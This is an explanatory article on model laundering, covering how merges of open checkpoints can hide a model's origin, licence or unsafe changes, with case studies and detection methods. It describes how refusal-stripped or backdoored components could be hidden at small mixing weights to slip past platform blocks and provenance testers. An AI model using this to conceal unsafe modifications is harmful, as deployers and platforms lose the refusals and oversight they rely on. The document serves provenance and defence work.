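# Model laundering: hiding a modified model inside a merge of open checkpoints, and how provenance records are meant to counter it

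## Open checkpoints, model merging and what laundering means

Model laundering means passing on an AI model in a way that keeps recipients from knowing which model it descends from, or what somebody changed in that model along the way. This is easy because developers publish many of their models for anyone to download, and anyone who has downloaded two related models can combine them into a third without any training, which is called model merging. Most people who merge models don't want to deceive anyone. They want, for example, one model that handles both code and mathematics, and cannot afford to train it. But the merged model has a new name and weights that match neither original, and the merging procedure doesn't require the uploader to list the models used.

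A neural network computes an output from an input by multiplying and adding with a long list of stored numbers called weights. A "7B" model has about seven billion of them. Training is the expensive search for weights that work, and a checkpoint is the file or set of files that stores them. A checkpoint is open if anyone may download it. People usually download a package, or artifact, that contains the weight files, a configuration file that describes the architecture, a tokenizer that splits text into the units the model processes, and documentation, of which the model card is the best-known form.

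Most developers start with an existing checkpoint, called the base model, and continue training it on a smaller set of examples from their field, such as medicine or law. This is called fine-tuning, and it costs a small fraction of what the original training did.

The results are mainly exchanged on Hugging Face, which *The Grand Software Supply Chain of AI Systems* (Cesarano and Monperrus, 2026) calls the de facto distribution hub for open-weight AI. In late October 2026, Hugging Face's *Models* page listed 3,192,960 models. The year had begun with 2.43 million, according to an account of the company's summer report on the Chinese financial news site Wallstreetcn (华尔街见闻, *过去7个月，美国开源模型向中国“抄作业”*, 2026). The same account says 85.6% of the models have fewer than 200 lifetime downloads, while 1.5% of repositories account for 99.2% of all downloads. That 1.5% is still some 44,000 repositories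 out of roughly three million. Many of them are closely related. Constellation Research, quoting the summer report, gives 151,448 derivatives for Alibaba's Qwen models alone, with 180 to 210 new ones a day.

A checkpoint's lineage is the set of models it actually descends from, whether or not anyone has recorded them. A fine-tune has one parent, but a merge has several, which may themselves be merges, so lineage can form a graph rather than a single chain. Cesarano and Monperrus find that current software records this graph only partially.

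### How people merge models

The simplest merge is a weighted average. Take two checkpoints of identical architecture, A and B, and write θ for the full list of a model's weights:

$$\theta_{merge} = \alpha\,\theta_A + \beta\,\theta_B, \qquad \alpha + \beta = 1$$

The computer applies this to every position in the list separately. The numbers α and β are the mixing weights, the shares that the two components have in the result. Here is the whole calculation for a "model" of three weights, with α = 0.6 and β = 0.4:

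| | Weight 1 | Weight 2 | Weight 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 0.50 | −0.20 | 1.00 |
| Component A | 0.70 | −0.20 | 0.90 |
| Component B | 0.50 | 0.10 | 1.20 |
| Merge | 0.62 | −0.08 | 1.02 |

The first entry is 0.6 × 0.70 + 0.4 × 0.50 = 0.62. A real merge repeats this calculation billions of times, which is still a tiny fraction of the computation that training needs. *When Privacy Hurts Mergeability* (2026), a study of merging under privacy constraints, cites the 2022 paper *Model soups* as a forerunner. In that paper, Mitchell Wortsman and colleagues averaged several fine-tuned models and gained accuracy without slowing the model down.

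Task arithmetic works with the changes that fine-tuning made. Subtract the base model from a fine-tuned model and what remains is its task vector, τ. In the table, A has the task vector (0.20, 0, −0.10) and B has (0, 0.30, 0.20). The merge adds scaled task vectors back onto the base:

$$\theta_{merge} = \theta_{base} + \alpha\,\tau_A + \beta\,\tau_B$$

If α and β sum to one, the base cancels out and the formula reduces to the weighted average; 0.50 + 0.6 × 0.20 gives the same 0.62. The weights don't have to sum to one, though. If both are 1, the merge adds the full change from each component to the base, giving (0.70, 0.10, 1.10). A negative weight subtracts a component's change from the base, which can weaken a skill or behavior that fine-tuning added.

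In the example, A lowered the third weight and B raised it, so the sum suits neither, which is a common problem in merging. TIES (2023) first trims each task vector to its largest entries, then picks the dominant sign at each position and averages only the entries with that sign. In the example, it would discard A's −0.10 and keep B's +0.20. DARE deletes a random share p of each task vector's entries and multiplies the rest by 1/(1 − p) to keep the expected change the same. Sparser task vectors overlap less, and *Defending Unauthorized Model Merging via Dual-Stage Weight Protection* (2025) explains that less overlap means less interference during merging.

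SLERP (spherical linear interpolation) treats the two models' weight lists as directions and moves along the arc between them rather than the straight line, which keeps the result from shrinking. Some hobbyists stack layers instead of averaging weights. For instance, they put layers 1 to 20 of one model before layers 11 to 32 of another, which produces a deeper network made of exact copies of the original layers. Free tools such as mergekit have made merging routine.

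*ATTNDIFF* (Zhang, Xu and colleagues, 2026) uses "merging" more loosely, to include methods that combine the output distributions of several models, even models with different architectures. These methods train a model to match the combined outputs, so they lose most of the compute savings that make weight merging attractive.

### Why averaging works at all

There is no obvious reason why averaging the weights of two working networks should produce a network that works.

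The standard explanation starts from the loss, a measure of how badly a model performs. Imagine every possible setting of the weights as a point in a landscape whose height is the loss. Training walks downhill into a basin. Fine-tuning then starts from the bottom of that basin and usually takes only a short walk, so two models that share a base end up in the same low region. Li, Pan and colleagues (2025), in *Do Not Merge My Model! Safeguarding Open-Source LLMs Against Unauthorized Model Merging*, rest their whole analysis on this property, linear mode connectivity: every point on the straight line between the two models also has low loss. In symbols, for every α between 0 and 1,

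$$L(\alpha\,\theta_A + (1-\alpha)\,\theta_B) \;\lesssim\; \alpha\,L(\theta_A) + (1-\alpha)\,L(\theta_B)$$

A merge is a point on that line. If a ridge separates the two models, the merge lands on it and performs badly.

Models from separate training runs usually have a ridge between them, even when they have the same architecture and do the same job equally well. One reason is that the order of a network's internal units is arbitrary. For example, a network with two hidden units can compute max(0, x) − max(0, −x), which equals x, using input weights (1, −1) and output weights (1, −1). Swapping the two units changes both sets of weights to (−1, 1), but the network still computes x. Averaging the two versions makes every weight zero, so the merged network outputs zero for every input.

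Researchers can sometimes repair this by searching for the reordering that lines two networks up. For each pair, the search takes computation proportional to the cube of the model's width, according to *Training Leaves Traces* (Thakur and Khoury, 2026). Li and colleagues use the same fact as a defence. They rewrite a model's attention weights so that it behaves the same but its weights are far from those of its siblings, which makes merges with those siblings fail.

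Heavy fine-tuning may be another exception, because it can move a model's parameters far from those of its base model. Zhang and colleagues compared Llama-2-7B with six public models that descend from it, using a similarity score computed from the parameters. The score was 0.9985 for the chatbot Vicuna, after fine-tuning on 370 million tokens (word fragments), and 0.5052 for the mathematics model Llemma, after 700 billion. The experiment tested ways of recognising descendants, so it does not establish where the edge of the basin lies.

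A plain average that performs well almost certainly has components from one family, which limits the models that can be hidden in it. A launderer still has many to choose from, since there are 151,448 Qwen derivatives.

### What counts as laundering

Several papers of 2026 use the vocabulary of laundering, and they do not draw the line in the same place.

Zhang and colleagues define laundering most broadly. Their launderer obtains a model's weights illicitly, then alters the parameters or architecture while keeping the model useful. The alterations include fine-tuning, pruning (deleting weights that contribute little), quantization (storing weights at lower precision), merging, and distillation (training a new model to imitate the old one's outputs). The setting is a property dispute in which an owner suspects a copy and wants to prove it. *From Representations to Computational Trajectories*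 (2026) describes the same problem without using the word "laundering", as modifications that preserve a model's main capabilities while hiding its relationship with the original.

Thakur and Khoury use "checkpoint laundering" much more narrowly, only for rearrangements that leave the model's function exactly the same, such as reordering hidden units, or multiplying the weights into a unit by some number and dividing the weights out of it by the same number. The swap in the two-unit network above is laundering in their sense, and its only effect is to spoil a comparison of the files. They treat fine-tuning, pruning and quantization as ordinary ways of producing a descendant, which may or may not be labeled truthfully.

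The narrow sense seems too narrow for most real cases, since someone who merges a restricted model into another without disclosing it has hidden its descent just as well. The wide sense is too broad if read as a list of techniques, because thousands of people fine-tune and merge models every day and say so. Laundering differs from ordinary reuse because it involves concealment. A merged file published with a full and accurate list of its components is not laundered, though an identical file may be if that list is removed.

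There is no settled view of whether a distilled model derives from its teacher. Zhang and colleagues treat distillation as a way of laundering a model, while Thakur and Khoury say that a student trained from fresh weights is not a weight descendant of its teacher, however well it mimics it. The networking company Cisco, which publishes a tool for tracing models, complains that licensors, standards bodies and laboratories all define derivation differently, so two reviewers can defensibly disagree about whether the same pair of models is related. Cisco has written its own rules, the Model Provenance Constitution. Chang, Shah and colleagues (2026) apply them in *Models don't have passports*, where formal distillation creates a provenance link but training on another model's synthetic data alone does not. Under that reading, a launderer could train a model on another's synthetic data and truthfully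 deny a provenance link.

Model laundering is easily confused with three related terms. Licence laundering, the subject of *Don't Trust the Label* (2026), occurs when a restrictive or unknown licence on a dataset or model becomes a permissive label further down the chain, which can happen through carelessness. Data laundering disguises what a model was trained on. In *Combating Data Laundering in LLM Training* (2026), a developer trains on reworded or restructured copies of someone's texts so that the usual test, which looks for signs of training on the originals, gives only weak evidence. Wang, Xiang and colleagues (2020), in *Information Laundering for Model Privacy*, use "information laundering" for a defence in which a model's owner deliberately alters the inputs and outputs of queries to make the model harder to copy.

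### What there is to hide

A launderer may want to hide a model's origin, its licence or an unsafe modification. The three are best considered separately, because evidence about one is often irrelevant to the others.

Hiding a model's origin lets a publisher claim somebody else's work or avoid questions about where the model comes from. Help Net Security's *Cisco releases open-source toolkit for verifying AI model lineage* warns that a model card may claim a model was trained from scratch when it is a modified copy. Descent from another developer's model is not by itself a sign of such hiding. Chang and colleagues found that of the 46 Nemotron models from the chip maker NVIDIA in one of their catalogues, 27 have Qwen base weights, nine descend from Meta's Llama and ten from NVIDIA's own models. NVIDIA documents this ancestry. Their point is that some buyers take the publisher's name as a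 statement of origin, when it only identifies who released the file.

A publisher can launder a model's licence as well as its lineage. Li and colleagues note that many models on Hugging Face carry terms such as CC BY-NC-ND 4.0, which allows anyone to download the model but forbids commercial use. Their "free rider" merges such a model into another one and sells the result. Unlike the attacker in Zhang and colleagues' scenario, the free rider doesn't need to break in, because the weights are already public. The obvious way to escape the terms is to hide the model's origin, but a publisher can also name the parent correctly on the model card and launder only the licence, by attaching one that the parent's owner never granted.

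Uploaders often label unsafe modifications openly. In October 2026, the trending list on Hugging Face included several models with "uncensored" or "abliterated" (hobbyist jargon for weights edited to suppress refusals) in their names, so people who download them know what they are getting. A quantized "uncensored" version of the image model Qwen-Image-2.1 showed 2.18 million downloads. Uploaders have a reason to hide such modifications once a platform starts removing them. Qazinform's *Download AI models before it’s too late* relays a report that Hugging Face took down a modified version of the Chinese model GLM-5.3 for violating its content policy. Someone could upload the same weights again as one component of a merge with a harmless name. People distributing a model with a backdoor, a behaviour that appears only when the input contains some trigger, have even more reason to hide the modification.

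An accurate record of a model's lineage may not help here. "Fine-tuned from GLM-5.3" can be true and still omit that the fine-tuning removed the model's refusals. A recipient can't find this out by opening the file either, because, as Cesarano and Monperrus point out, nobody can infer from inspection alone how trained weights will behave.

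## The case that a merge can hide where a model came from

A recipient can't tell which models went into a merged model by opening its file, because the weights aren't labeled by source. The usual ways of tracing a copy don't help much either.

The quickest of these is to compare hashes. A hash is a short string that a computer calculates from a file's contents, and changing a single digit in the file gives a completely different string. A platform could check every upload against a list of known models' hashes, which would catch an unaltered copy under a new name but not a merge. In the three-weight example above, the merged weights were 0.62, −0.08 and 1.02. Neither component has any of those numbers in the same position, so the merged file's hash matches neither component's.

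Merging changes a model's file hash, but so does one step of fine-tuning or saving the weights at lower precision. A merge that stacks layers changes the hash of the whole file, but each copied layer is still identical to the original, so hashes taken layer by layer would normally match.

Merging also leaves no training log. A company that trains a large model saves intermediate checkpoints and records the loss during training, and it can produce these records if somebody disputes where the model came from. The only thing to record about a merge is its recipe, meaning the components and their mixing weights, which fits in a few lines that the person who ran the merge can keep or delete. The missing log can count against a launderer who claims to have trained a model from scratch, but only if somebody is in a position to demand the log, and a person downloading a free model usually isn't.

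The remaining evidence of a model's origin is the publisher's own description. Help Net Security notes that people can falsify documentation and strip or edit metadata, and that many repositories give little cryptographic assurance about a model's origin or later changes. The configuration file doesn't establish the model's origin either, because models from Meta, Alibaba, DeepSeek and Mistral share the same building blocks.

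*Defending Unauthorized Model Merging via Dual-Stage Weight Protection* makes the argument most directly, stating that blending parameters "inherently conceals the provenance of individual weights". The free rider in this paper already has a model fine-tuned from the same base as the victim's, but can't afford retraining or distillation. The low cost of merging is a large part of the threat, because it lets almost anyone disguise a model, including people without the budget for other methods.

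However, the paper assumes that merging hides a model's origin. It counts a merge as successful if the merged model does the victim's task about as well as the original while keeping the free rider's own skill, even if the victim could identify it immediately.

### Who hides what from whom

A developer may want to hide a model's origin from its licensor. Moonshot AI, the Chinese company that makes the Kimi models, allows commercial use of Kimi K2.5, but a product with more than 100 million monthly users, or more than $20 million in monthly revenue, must prominently display the name "Kimi K2.5" (quoted in Willison, 2026). The terms for Kimi K3, whose weights came out in July 2026, are stricter. A company that sells access to models needs a separate agreement with Moonshot once it and its affiliates take in more than $20 million over twelve months.

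Both conditions extend to derivative works, which presumably include merges, so merging doesn't cancel the obligation. It only makes it harder for Moonshot to find out who is bound by it. Moonshot then loses the credit and possibly a fee, and may have to compete with a model built from its own work.

A vendor may also want to hide a component from a buyer who restricts suppliers, such as a government agency that avoids models from certain countries. How much this harms the buyer depends on the reason for the restriction. An undisclosed component matters little if the agency fears that a foreign company could read its data or shut the service down, because, as Chang and colleagues point out, a buyer can run a foreign open-weight model without the original publisher keeping any access or control. But a buyer worried about a flaw or a planted behaviour in the weights needs to know the model's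 lineage, which can't be learned from the last publisher's nationality. Chang and colleagues cite experiments in which deliberately built backdoors survived later fine-tuning, though they add that this doesn't show that every inherited trait survives every change. There can also be legal consequences, and Help Net Security mentions the extra questions that arise when a model turns out to derive from one trained in a country subject to export controls.

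Merging is not much use to this vendor, though. The components of an ordinary merge must share a base, so a merge of two Qwen fine-tunes is still a Qwen derivative. The vendor can obscure which fine-tunes went in, but that doesn't help with a buyer who objects to all Qwen models.

The remaining motive is to get a model without its safeguards past a hosting platform or a deployer. Such models are common. Hugging Face lists more than 8,000 under the search term "abliterated", according to CBS News' *Open-weight AI models are more vulnerable to manipulation and can lack oversight*. A platform that removes one of them can block its name and hash, but neither block would stop a merge that contains it, so the platform can no longer enforce its own rules. A deployer, such as a company building a customer chatbot, loses refusals it assumed the model had. How much of the modification reaches the merged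 model depends on the mixing weights and the other components, and a merge can also be harmful when all its components were harmless.

All of these recipients are worse off when a component later turns out to be faulty. Suppose a publisher withdraws a medical fine-tune because researchers found that it gives dangerous dosing advice for children. A hospital that knows it runs this fine-tune can switch it off the same day, but a hospital running a merge that contains a 40% share of it has no reason to think the warning applies. If the second hospital notices bad advice itself, its engineers can't tell without a lineage whether the fault began in the model, a parent, a related model or a fine-tuning step, a problem that Help Net Security describes. Someone who merges four models and forgets to write down which ones leaves the hospital in the same position as a dishonest publisher would.

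### Composer 2 and Kimi K2.5

The clearest public example of a vendor not naming a base model involves further training instead of merging. Cursor, an American company, sells a programming tool with its own AI models. It launched one called Composer 2 on 19 March 2026, according to eWeek's *Cursor AI Admits Composer 2 Was Built on Moonshot’s Kimi Tech* (2026). In the launch post, *Introducing Composer 2* (2026), Cursor credited the improvement to "our first continued pretraining run". The post didn't name an earlier model, but readers could tell there was one if they knew that continued pretraining means training an existing model further on a large body of data.

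VentureBeat's *Cursor’s Composer 2 was secretly built on a Chinese AI model* reports that the underlying model's name came out within hours. A developer called Fynn inspected the traffic between the Cursor program and its servers and found a model identifier containing "kimi-k2p5-rl". Fynn's post about it drew 2.6 million views.

Lee Robinson, Cursor's vice-president of developer education, confirmed the connection. In a 20 March post that Dataconomy reproduces, he wrote that only about a quarter of the compute spent on the final model came from the base, and that Cursor was following the licence. Aman Sanger, a co-founder, conceded that "it was a miss to not mention the Kimi base", and Cursor promised to disclose the base model next time. In a statement the same day, which Willison quotes in full, Moonshot said it was proud that Kimi K2.5 had provided the foundation. It added that Cursor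 had access through the hosting company Fireworks AI, as part of "an authorized commercial partnership".

Cursor has since been open about the base. Its *Composer 2 Technical Report* (2026), also from March, explains that Cursor chose Kimi K2.5 after testing candidates on its own code, on coding knowledge and on state tracking, and considering how efficiently they would run. In *A technical report on Composer 2*, Rush thanks the Kimi team. *Cursor Fits Its Model to Its Agent* reports that the successor, Composer 2.5, has the same base.

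Moonshot's statement indicates that the use was authorised, so this looks like a case between vendor and buyer, in which Cursor's customers didn't know where the model came from. VentureBeat infers two motives: Cursor's valuation of $29.3 billion depended on its reputation as a research company, and government and business customers increasingly care whether a supplier is Chinese. Both are plausible, but Sanger admitted the omission without giving a reason. VentureBeat also suggests that Cursor may not have met the licence's naming requirement at first, but that is hard to reconcile with Robinson's statement, and Moonshot did not complain.

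The discovery depended partly on luck. Customers use Composer 2 through Cursor's servers and cannot examine its weights. Fynn noted that the previous model, Composer 1.5, had blocked the same kind of inspection, and Cursor soon blocked it for Composer 2 as well. KrASIA's *Coding tools Cursor and Windsurf found using Chinese AI in latest releases* had already linked earlier products from both companies to Chinese models.

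### Llama3-V and MiniCPM

An older dispute concerns Llama3-V, a model that anyone could download and that takes both images and text as input. A team of three released it on 29 May 2024. The team claimed that it matched large models such as OpenAI's GPT-4V after pretraining that cost only $500, according to TMTPost's *Stanford AI Team Apologizes For Plagiarizing Chinese University's Model*. Two of the developers, Aksh Garg and Siddharth Sharma, were Stanford undergraduates, and the third, Mustafa Aljadery, was not at Stanford.

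The Hugging Face user pzc163 soon accused Llama3-V's developers, in a discussion on the site, of copying MiniCPM-Llama3-V 2.5, a model from Tsinghua University and the Chinese company ModelBest. The user wrote that Llama3-V had the same structure, configuration and code with the variables renamed, and that its tokenizer included special tokens that the MiniCPM team had only just defined. The user also wrote that the developers had deleted a question about this from their GitHub page.

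The MiniCPM team posted its results in the discussion. Llama3-V's weights ran correctly on MiniCPM's code once the team had renamed the parameters. The team then tested several models on 1,000 images of characters from bamboo slips of China's Warring States period. It had labelled the training images for this task itself and had not published them. Llama3-V and MiniCPM gave the same reading for 87% of the test images, while no other pair of models agreed on any. Llama3-V made 236 errors and MiniCPM made 194, with 182 in common. The team thought Llama3-V looked "somewhat similar to a noised version" of its own model, meaning the same weights with small random changes.

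TechNode's *Stanford AI project authors apologize for plagiarizing Chinese large language model* (2024) reports that ModelBest published its findings on 2 June. The two students admitted the same day that "our architecture is very similar", and on 3 June they apologised and said they had taken the model down, according to South China Morning Post's *Stanford University team apologises over claims they copied Chinese project*. Times Higher Education's *Chinese media turns Stanford AI plagiarism into ‘propaganda’* (2024) quotes a statement in which Garg wrote that they were disappointed in themselves "for not doing the diligence to verify the originality of this work". Jeroen Groenewegen-Lau of the Mercator Institute for China Studies told the magazine that such borrowing is normal "as long as sources are properly credited".

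In the apology, Garg admitted a failure to check for earlier work but did not say that anyone had copied weights. The bamboo test results are still very hard to reconcile with independent training, because nobody outside the MiniCPM team was supposed to have the images. The team was evaluating its own accusation, but it uploaded a copy of Llama3-V's weights so that others could repeat the comparison.

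The Llama3-V episode suggests that hashes are not a reliable way to trace a model, but also that a new hash does not make a copy safe from discovery. If Llama3-V was a copy with added noise, its file would have matched no public file, just like a merge, yet it lasted only five days. The MiniCPM team had the unusual advantage of being able to test for an unpublished skill that no other model should have had. The owner of an ordinary coding or chat fine-tune may have nothing so distinctive to test for.

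### Unsafe models hidden in merges

None of the sources consulted documents a case in which someone deliberately hid an unsafe model inside a merge. The evidence for that threat consists of laboratory work and cases like Composer 2 and Llama3-V, in which developers failed to give credit. Neither of those models was known to be a merge, and neither complaint was about safety. There is at least one public dispute over an alleged undisclosed merge, Rio 3.5.

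The lack of reported cases is hard to interpret, because there would be no reports if concealment had worked or if nobody had tried it. Many distributors of models without safeguards have little reason to hide the modification, since they advertise it. Someone distributing a backdoored model does have a reason to hide it. The experiments that Chang and colleagues cite make such an attack more credible, but they deal with later training and distillation, not merging.

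## The case that the weights of a merge reveal its parts

Merging changes nearly every number in a model's file, but a simple merge changes all of them by the same rule. Anyone who has the checkpoints that were merged can check whether a suspect model follows that rule with a few lines of arithmetic and without the publisher's help. The MiniCPM team relied on an unpublished skill to show that Llama3-V resembled its own model, but the weights alone can be enough to show that a model is a plain weighted average of known checkpoints.

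### The subtraction test

Suppose a publisher releases a model R, and somebody suspects that it is a weighted average of two public models, N and Q. If so,

$$R = \alpha N + (1-\alpha)\,Q$$

and subtracting Q from both sides gives

$$R - Q = \alpha\,(N - Q)$$

The tester can compute both differences because all three files are public. If the suspicion is right, R differs from Q in the same way that N does, but by less. This has to hold in every tensor, a separate block of weights in the file, such as one attention matrix in one layer. A large model has hundreds of tensors, and an unrelated model is very unlikely to give the same α in all of them. People made this comparison in the dispute over Rio 3.5.

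The three-weight models from earlier show how this works. The merge was (0.62, −0.08, 1.02). Subtracting component B from the merge leaves (0.12, −0.18, −0.18), and subtracting B from component A leaves (0.20, −0.30, −0.30). Each number in the first result is 0.6 times the matching number in the second, and 0.6 was A's mixing weight.

Real files rarely fit this neatly, so the tester needs an estimate of α and a measure of how good the fit is. Write d for R − Q and v for N − Q. The least-squares estimate is the α that makes the squared errors between d and αv add up to as little as possible:

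$$\hat\alpha = \frac{d \cdot v}{v \cdot v}$$

The dot means multiplying matching entries and adding up the products. In the example this gives 0.132 / 0.22 = 0.6. The fit is the cosine of the angle between the two differences:

$$\cos(d, v) = \frac{d \cdot v}{\lVert d\rVert\,\lVert v\rVert}$$

where ‖d‖ is the length of d, the square root of d · d. The cosine is 1 if the lists are proportional and 0 if they are perpendicular. It ignores length, so a component with a mixing weight of 0.05 gives the same perfect score as one with 0.95, provided the two suspected models account for the whole merge. Whatever the fit leaves over is the residual, d − α̂v.

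An unrelated fine-tune should score far lower because a model can move in so many directions. Two random lists of n numbers typically have a cosine of about 1/√n in size, which is 0.000012 for seven billion weights. But fine-tuning isn't random, so two chat models that learned from similar conversations will probably have moved some weights the same way. Even separately trained models can have some similarity. Thakur and Khoury measured a cosine of 0.089 between the raw weights of Llama-2-7B and OpenLLaMA, an independent reproduction, and 0.158 between Llama-3-8B and Mistral-7B. Those figures compare whole models, not their differences from a base, so they don't supply a cutoff for this test. The tester has to find one by scoring several fine-tunes of the same base that are unrelated to the suspect.

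The result also depends on which model the tester subtracts. Suppose Q is itself a fine-tune, and R is an honest, independent fine-tune of the same base. Then R − Q equals τ_R − τ_Q, and N − Q equals τ_N − τ_Q. Both contain Q's task vector, so they resemble each other even if R and N have nothing in common beyond the base. If the three task vectors are perpendicular and equal in length, the cosine is exactly 0.5, but it is 0 if the tester subtracts the base model instead. A score of 0.5 could therefore be a strong sign of merging if the tester subtracted the base, but no sign of it if the tester subtracted Q.

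### Several components, and one that is missing from the list

A tester may have a whole list of suspected components. In that case, subtract the base from the suspect model and from every candidate, then look for the mixing weights that best rebuild the suspect's change from the candidates' task vectors. If those vectors are the columns of a matrix T, least squares gives

$$\hat{\boldsymbol\alpha} = (T^{\top}T)^{-1}\,T^{\top}(R - \theta_{base})$$

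To estimate the mixing weights of ten candidates, the computer only has to take 65 dot products and then solve ten equations. A candidate that wasn't in the merge should have a mixing weight near zero.

In the small example, the merge differs from the base by (0.12, 0.12, 0.02). Only A changed the first weight, by 0.20, so A's share must be 0.6. B's share must be 0.4, because only B changed the second weight, by 0.30. The third weight confirms these shares, since 0.6 × (−0.10) + 0.4 × 0.20 = 0.02. A 7B model gives seven billion such equations for a few unknowns, so a wrong list of components is very unlikely to fit by chance.

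When two candidates are nearly identical, such as successive versions of one fine-tune, the fit can determine their combined share of the merge but not each one's share. A candidate that wasn't in the merge can also get a positive mixing weight if it resembles a component that the tester left off the list.

The missing component is the more serious problem. Take two perpendicular task vectors of equal length, and a merge that adds 0.6 of one and 0.1 of the other to the base. The publisher discloses only the larger component. The cosine between the merge's change and the disclosed task vector is

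$$\frac{0.6}{\sqrt{0.6^2 + 0.1^2}} = 0.986$$

A high cosine, such as the 0.986 here, shows that a component is present but doesn't rule out others. The estimate of the disclosed component's mixing weight is exactly right, at 0.6, yet the residual is 16% as long as the whole change and consists entirely of the undisclosed model. A tester could easily dismiss that residual as noise and conclude that the disclosed component explains the model.

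The tester also can't treat every residual as a hidden component, because rounding leaves one too. Many models store their weights in a 16-bit format called bfloat16, which can only represent multiples of 1/128 between 1 and 2. The computer therefore saves the example's third weight, 1.02, as 1.0234. The error of 0.0034 is small compared with the weight, but it is 17% of the 0.02 by which the merge moved the weight from the base. On average, rounding in this format shifts a weight by roughly 0.15% of its size. If the merge changed the weights by 1%, rounding leaves a residual about 15% as long as the change, almost the same as the hidden component's 16%.

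A tester can check whether a residual comes from rounding. Rounding can't move a weight by more than half the gap between neighbouring storable values, so larger errors need another explanation. The tester can also repeat the suspected merge, round the result, and compare it with the published file. A perfect match would leave no residual, but an imperfect one isn't conclusive, since merging programs may round at different steps. A residual that points along some public model's task vector is very unlikely to come from rounding. One that is too big for rounding and matches no candidate could come from an unpublished component or a little extra training.

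### When hiding is hard

A merge is hardest to hide when its components are public and share a base model, there are few candidates to check, the recipe is simple, the tester has the weights, and nobody trained the merged model for long afterwards.

It matters that the components are public, because an investigator can subtract only weights they have. A launderer could use a privately fine-tuned component, but if it was made by briefly training a public model, it will still contain most of that model's task vector. The launderer also can't easily avoid using components with a shared base, because ordinary merging requires one.

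A larger pool of candidates takes more work to check and makes a good match weaker evidence. A 7B model in 16-bit format takes up 14 gigabytes, so comparing a suspect with 10,000 fine-tunes means reading 140 terabytes. The best match out of 10,000 will also look better than the best out of five, even if none of the candidates is a component of the merge.

The right calculation depends on the merge recipe. If the launderer used a different mixing weight in each layer, the tester can fit each tensor separately. TIES is harder to fit because it drops some entries and keeps others, so no single number describes its effect on a tensor. DARE's random deletions reduce the expected cosine between a task vector and its thinned version to √(1 − p), which is 0.32 when p is 0.9. That is a poor fit but still far above 0.000012. The tester can improve the fit by leaving out weights that still equal the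 base's, since those are mostly the deleted ones.

Without the weights, none of this is possible, so Cursor's customers could not have run a subtraction test on Composer 2.

Training after the merge changes the weights further. If this later change is perpendicular to the merge's change and r times as long, the cosine between the merge's change and the total change falls from 1 to 1/√(1 + r²), which is 0.71 when the two are equally long and 0.32 when the later change is three times as long. A launderer can keep training until little of the signal is left, but has to pay for that training.

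Within the merge itself, a launderer has to give the hidden component enough weight to pass on the behaviour they want and little enough to avoid attention. With the disclosed component fixed at 0.6, and the two task vectors again perpendicular and equally long, the numbers are:

| Hidden component's mixing weight | Cosine with the disclosed component | Cosine with the hidden component |
|---|---|---|
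| 0.05 | 0.997 | 0.083 |
| 0.10 | 0.986 | 0.164 |
| 0.20 | 0.949 | 0.316 |
| 0.30 | 0.894 | 0.447 |

At a merge weight of 0.05, the hidden component is nearly undetectable to someone who checks only the disclosed one, but the merge contains only a twentieth of the hidden component's change. The algebra doesn't determine whether removing a refusal or planting a backdoor still works at that strength, though some behaviours may need very little of the change.

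Even the 0.083 in the right-hand column is thousands of times the chance level for a 7B model, so a tester who tries the hidden model as a candidate will probably notice it, unless fine-tunes of the same base that aren't in the merge score about as high. A small mixing weight mainly helps the launderer against testers who don't have the right candidate.

### Recognising a family without subtraction

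Subtraction works only if weights at the same position in two files do the same job. Reordering a network's hidden units breaks this match without changing the model's behaviour. When Thakur and Khoury did this to fine-tuned models from four families, a direct cosine between the weights lost over 93% of its signal. Several research groups have looked for fingerprints that survive such changes. Fingerprints are already in the model, so tests based on them also work on old models whose developers inserted no mark before release.

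Thakur and Khoury's own method, from August 2026, is the centered residual signature. ("Residual" here refers to a part of the architecture, not to a leftover.) Most language models consist of blocks that each add a correction to their input. Part of a block spreads the input over many hidden units with one matrix, W_in, and gathers the results with another, W_out. The test multiplies the two:

$$M = W_{out}W_{in}$$

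Multiplying matrices adds up the contributions of all the hidden units, so their order doesn't affect the result. The two-unit network from earlier had input weights (1, −1) and output weights (1, −1), which gives 1 × 1 + (−1) × (−1) = 2. After swapping the units, the sum is still 2. Scaling up the weights into a unit and scaling down those out of it by the same factor also leaves the sum unchanged.

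All trained models of this kind have unusually large values along the diagonal of M, whether or not they are related. Thakur and Khoury therefore center M by subtracting the diagonal's average. In their tests on small GPT-2-style models, this reduced the similarity between independent models from 0.027 to 0.0015. They then average the cosine similarity between matching blocks of two models. They count the two models as related if their score is higher than the reference model's score with any independently trained model.

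For Llama-2-7B, the scores were 0.995 with its chat version, 0.996 with Vicuna and 0.336 with CodeLlama, which had far more training. Seven independently trained models with the same architecture all scored close to zero. The paper's text gives their scores as below 0.00005, but its table lists one at 0.0004, which is still about 800 times lower than CodeLlama's. The number of comparison models is a stronger concern, because under the paper's formula seven of them can't give a p-value below 1/8, however clear the gap looks.

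The "LoRA merge" in the paper's main results folds a small add-on, trained instead of the whole network, back into that network. It does not combine several models. The paper tests merges of separate models only on small 16-block networks, averaging a reference model with an independently trained donor at five mixing weights. The score rose with the reference's share and separated shares of 0.5 or more from smaller ones without error. Plain cosine similarity between the weights did equally well. These results are encouraging, but merges usually combine models derived from the same base, and detecting a model that makes up most of a merge is much easier than detecting one that makes up a tenth of it.

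*Ghost in the Transformer* (Wang, Ma and colleagues, 2026) looks at attention instead, the mechanism that sets how much each token draws on the others. Its method, GhostSpec, also multiplies matrices in pairs so that reordering and rescaling cancel out. It then computes the singular values of each product, which measure how strongly the product stretches its input along each of its main directions. Earlier research had found that fine-tuning mostly affects the small singular values, so GhostSpec keeps the large ones, rescales them to run from 0 to 1, and compares them layer by layer. If the models have different numbers of layers, it searches for the best pairing, with a penalty for skipped layers.

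On 55 pairs of models, GhostSpec's two versions reached F1 scores of 0.987 and 0.973. F1 accounts for both missed relatives and false matches, and its maximum is 1. Wang and colleagues chose each method's threshold to maximise F1 on those same pairs, which makes the comparison with rival methods fair but probably inflates every method's score.

GhostSpec can identify the family a merge belongs to, but it can't distinguish a merge from a fine-tune or identify which fine-tunes went into the merge. A SLERP merge from the Llama-2 family scored 0.976 against Llama-2-7B, and so did Vicuna, an ordinary fine-tune. With Mistral-7B as the reference, a merge called Triunvirato-7b scored 0.9759 and a fine-tune called OpenHermes scored 0.9760. A fingerprint that survives fine-tuning has to be insensitive to the changes that distinguish one fine-tune from another, and a merge of fine-tunes from the same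 base model mixes only those changes.

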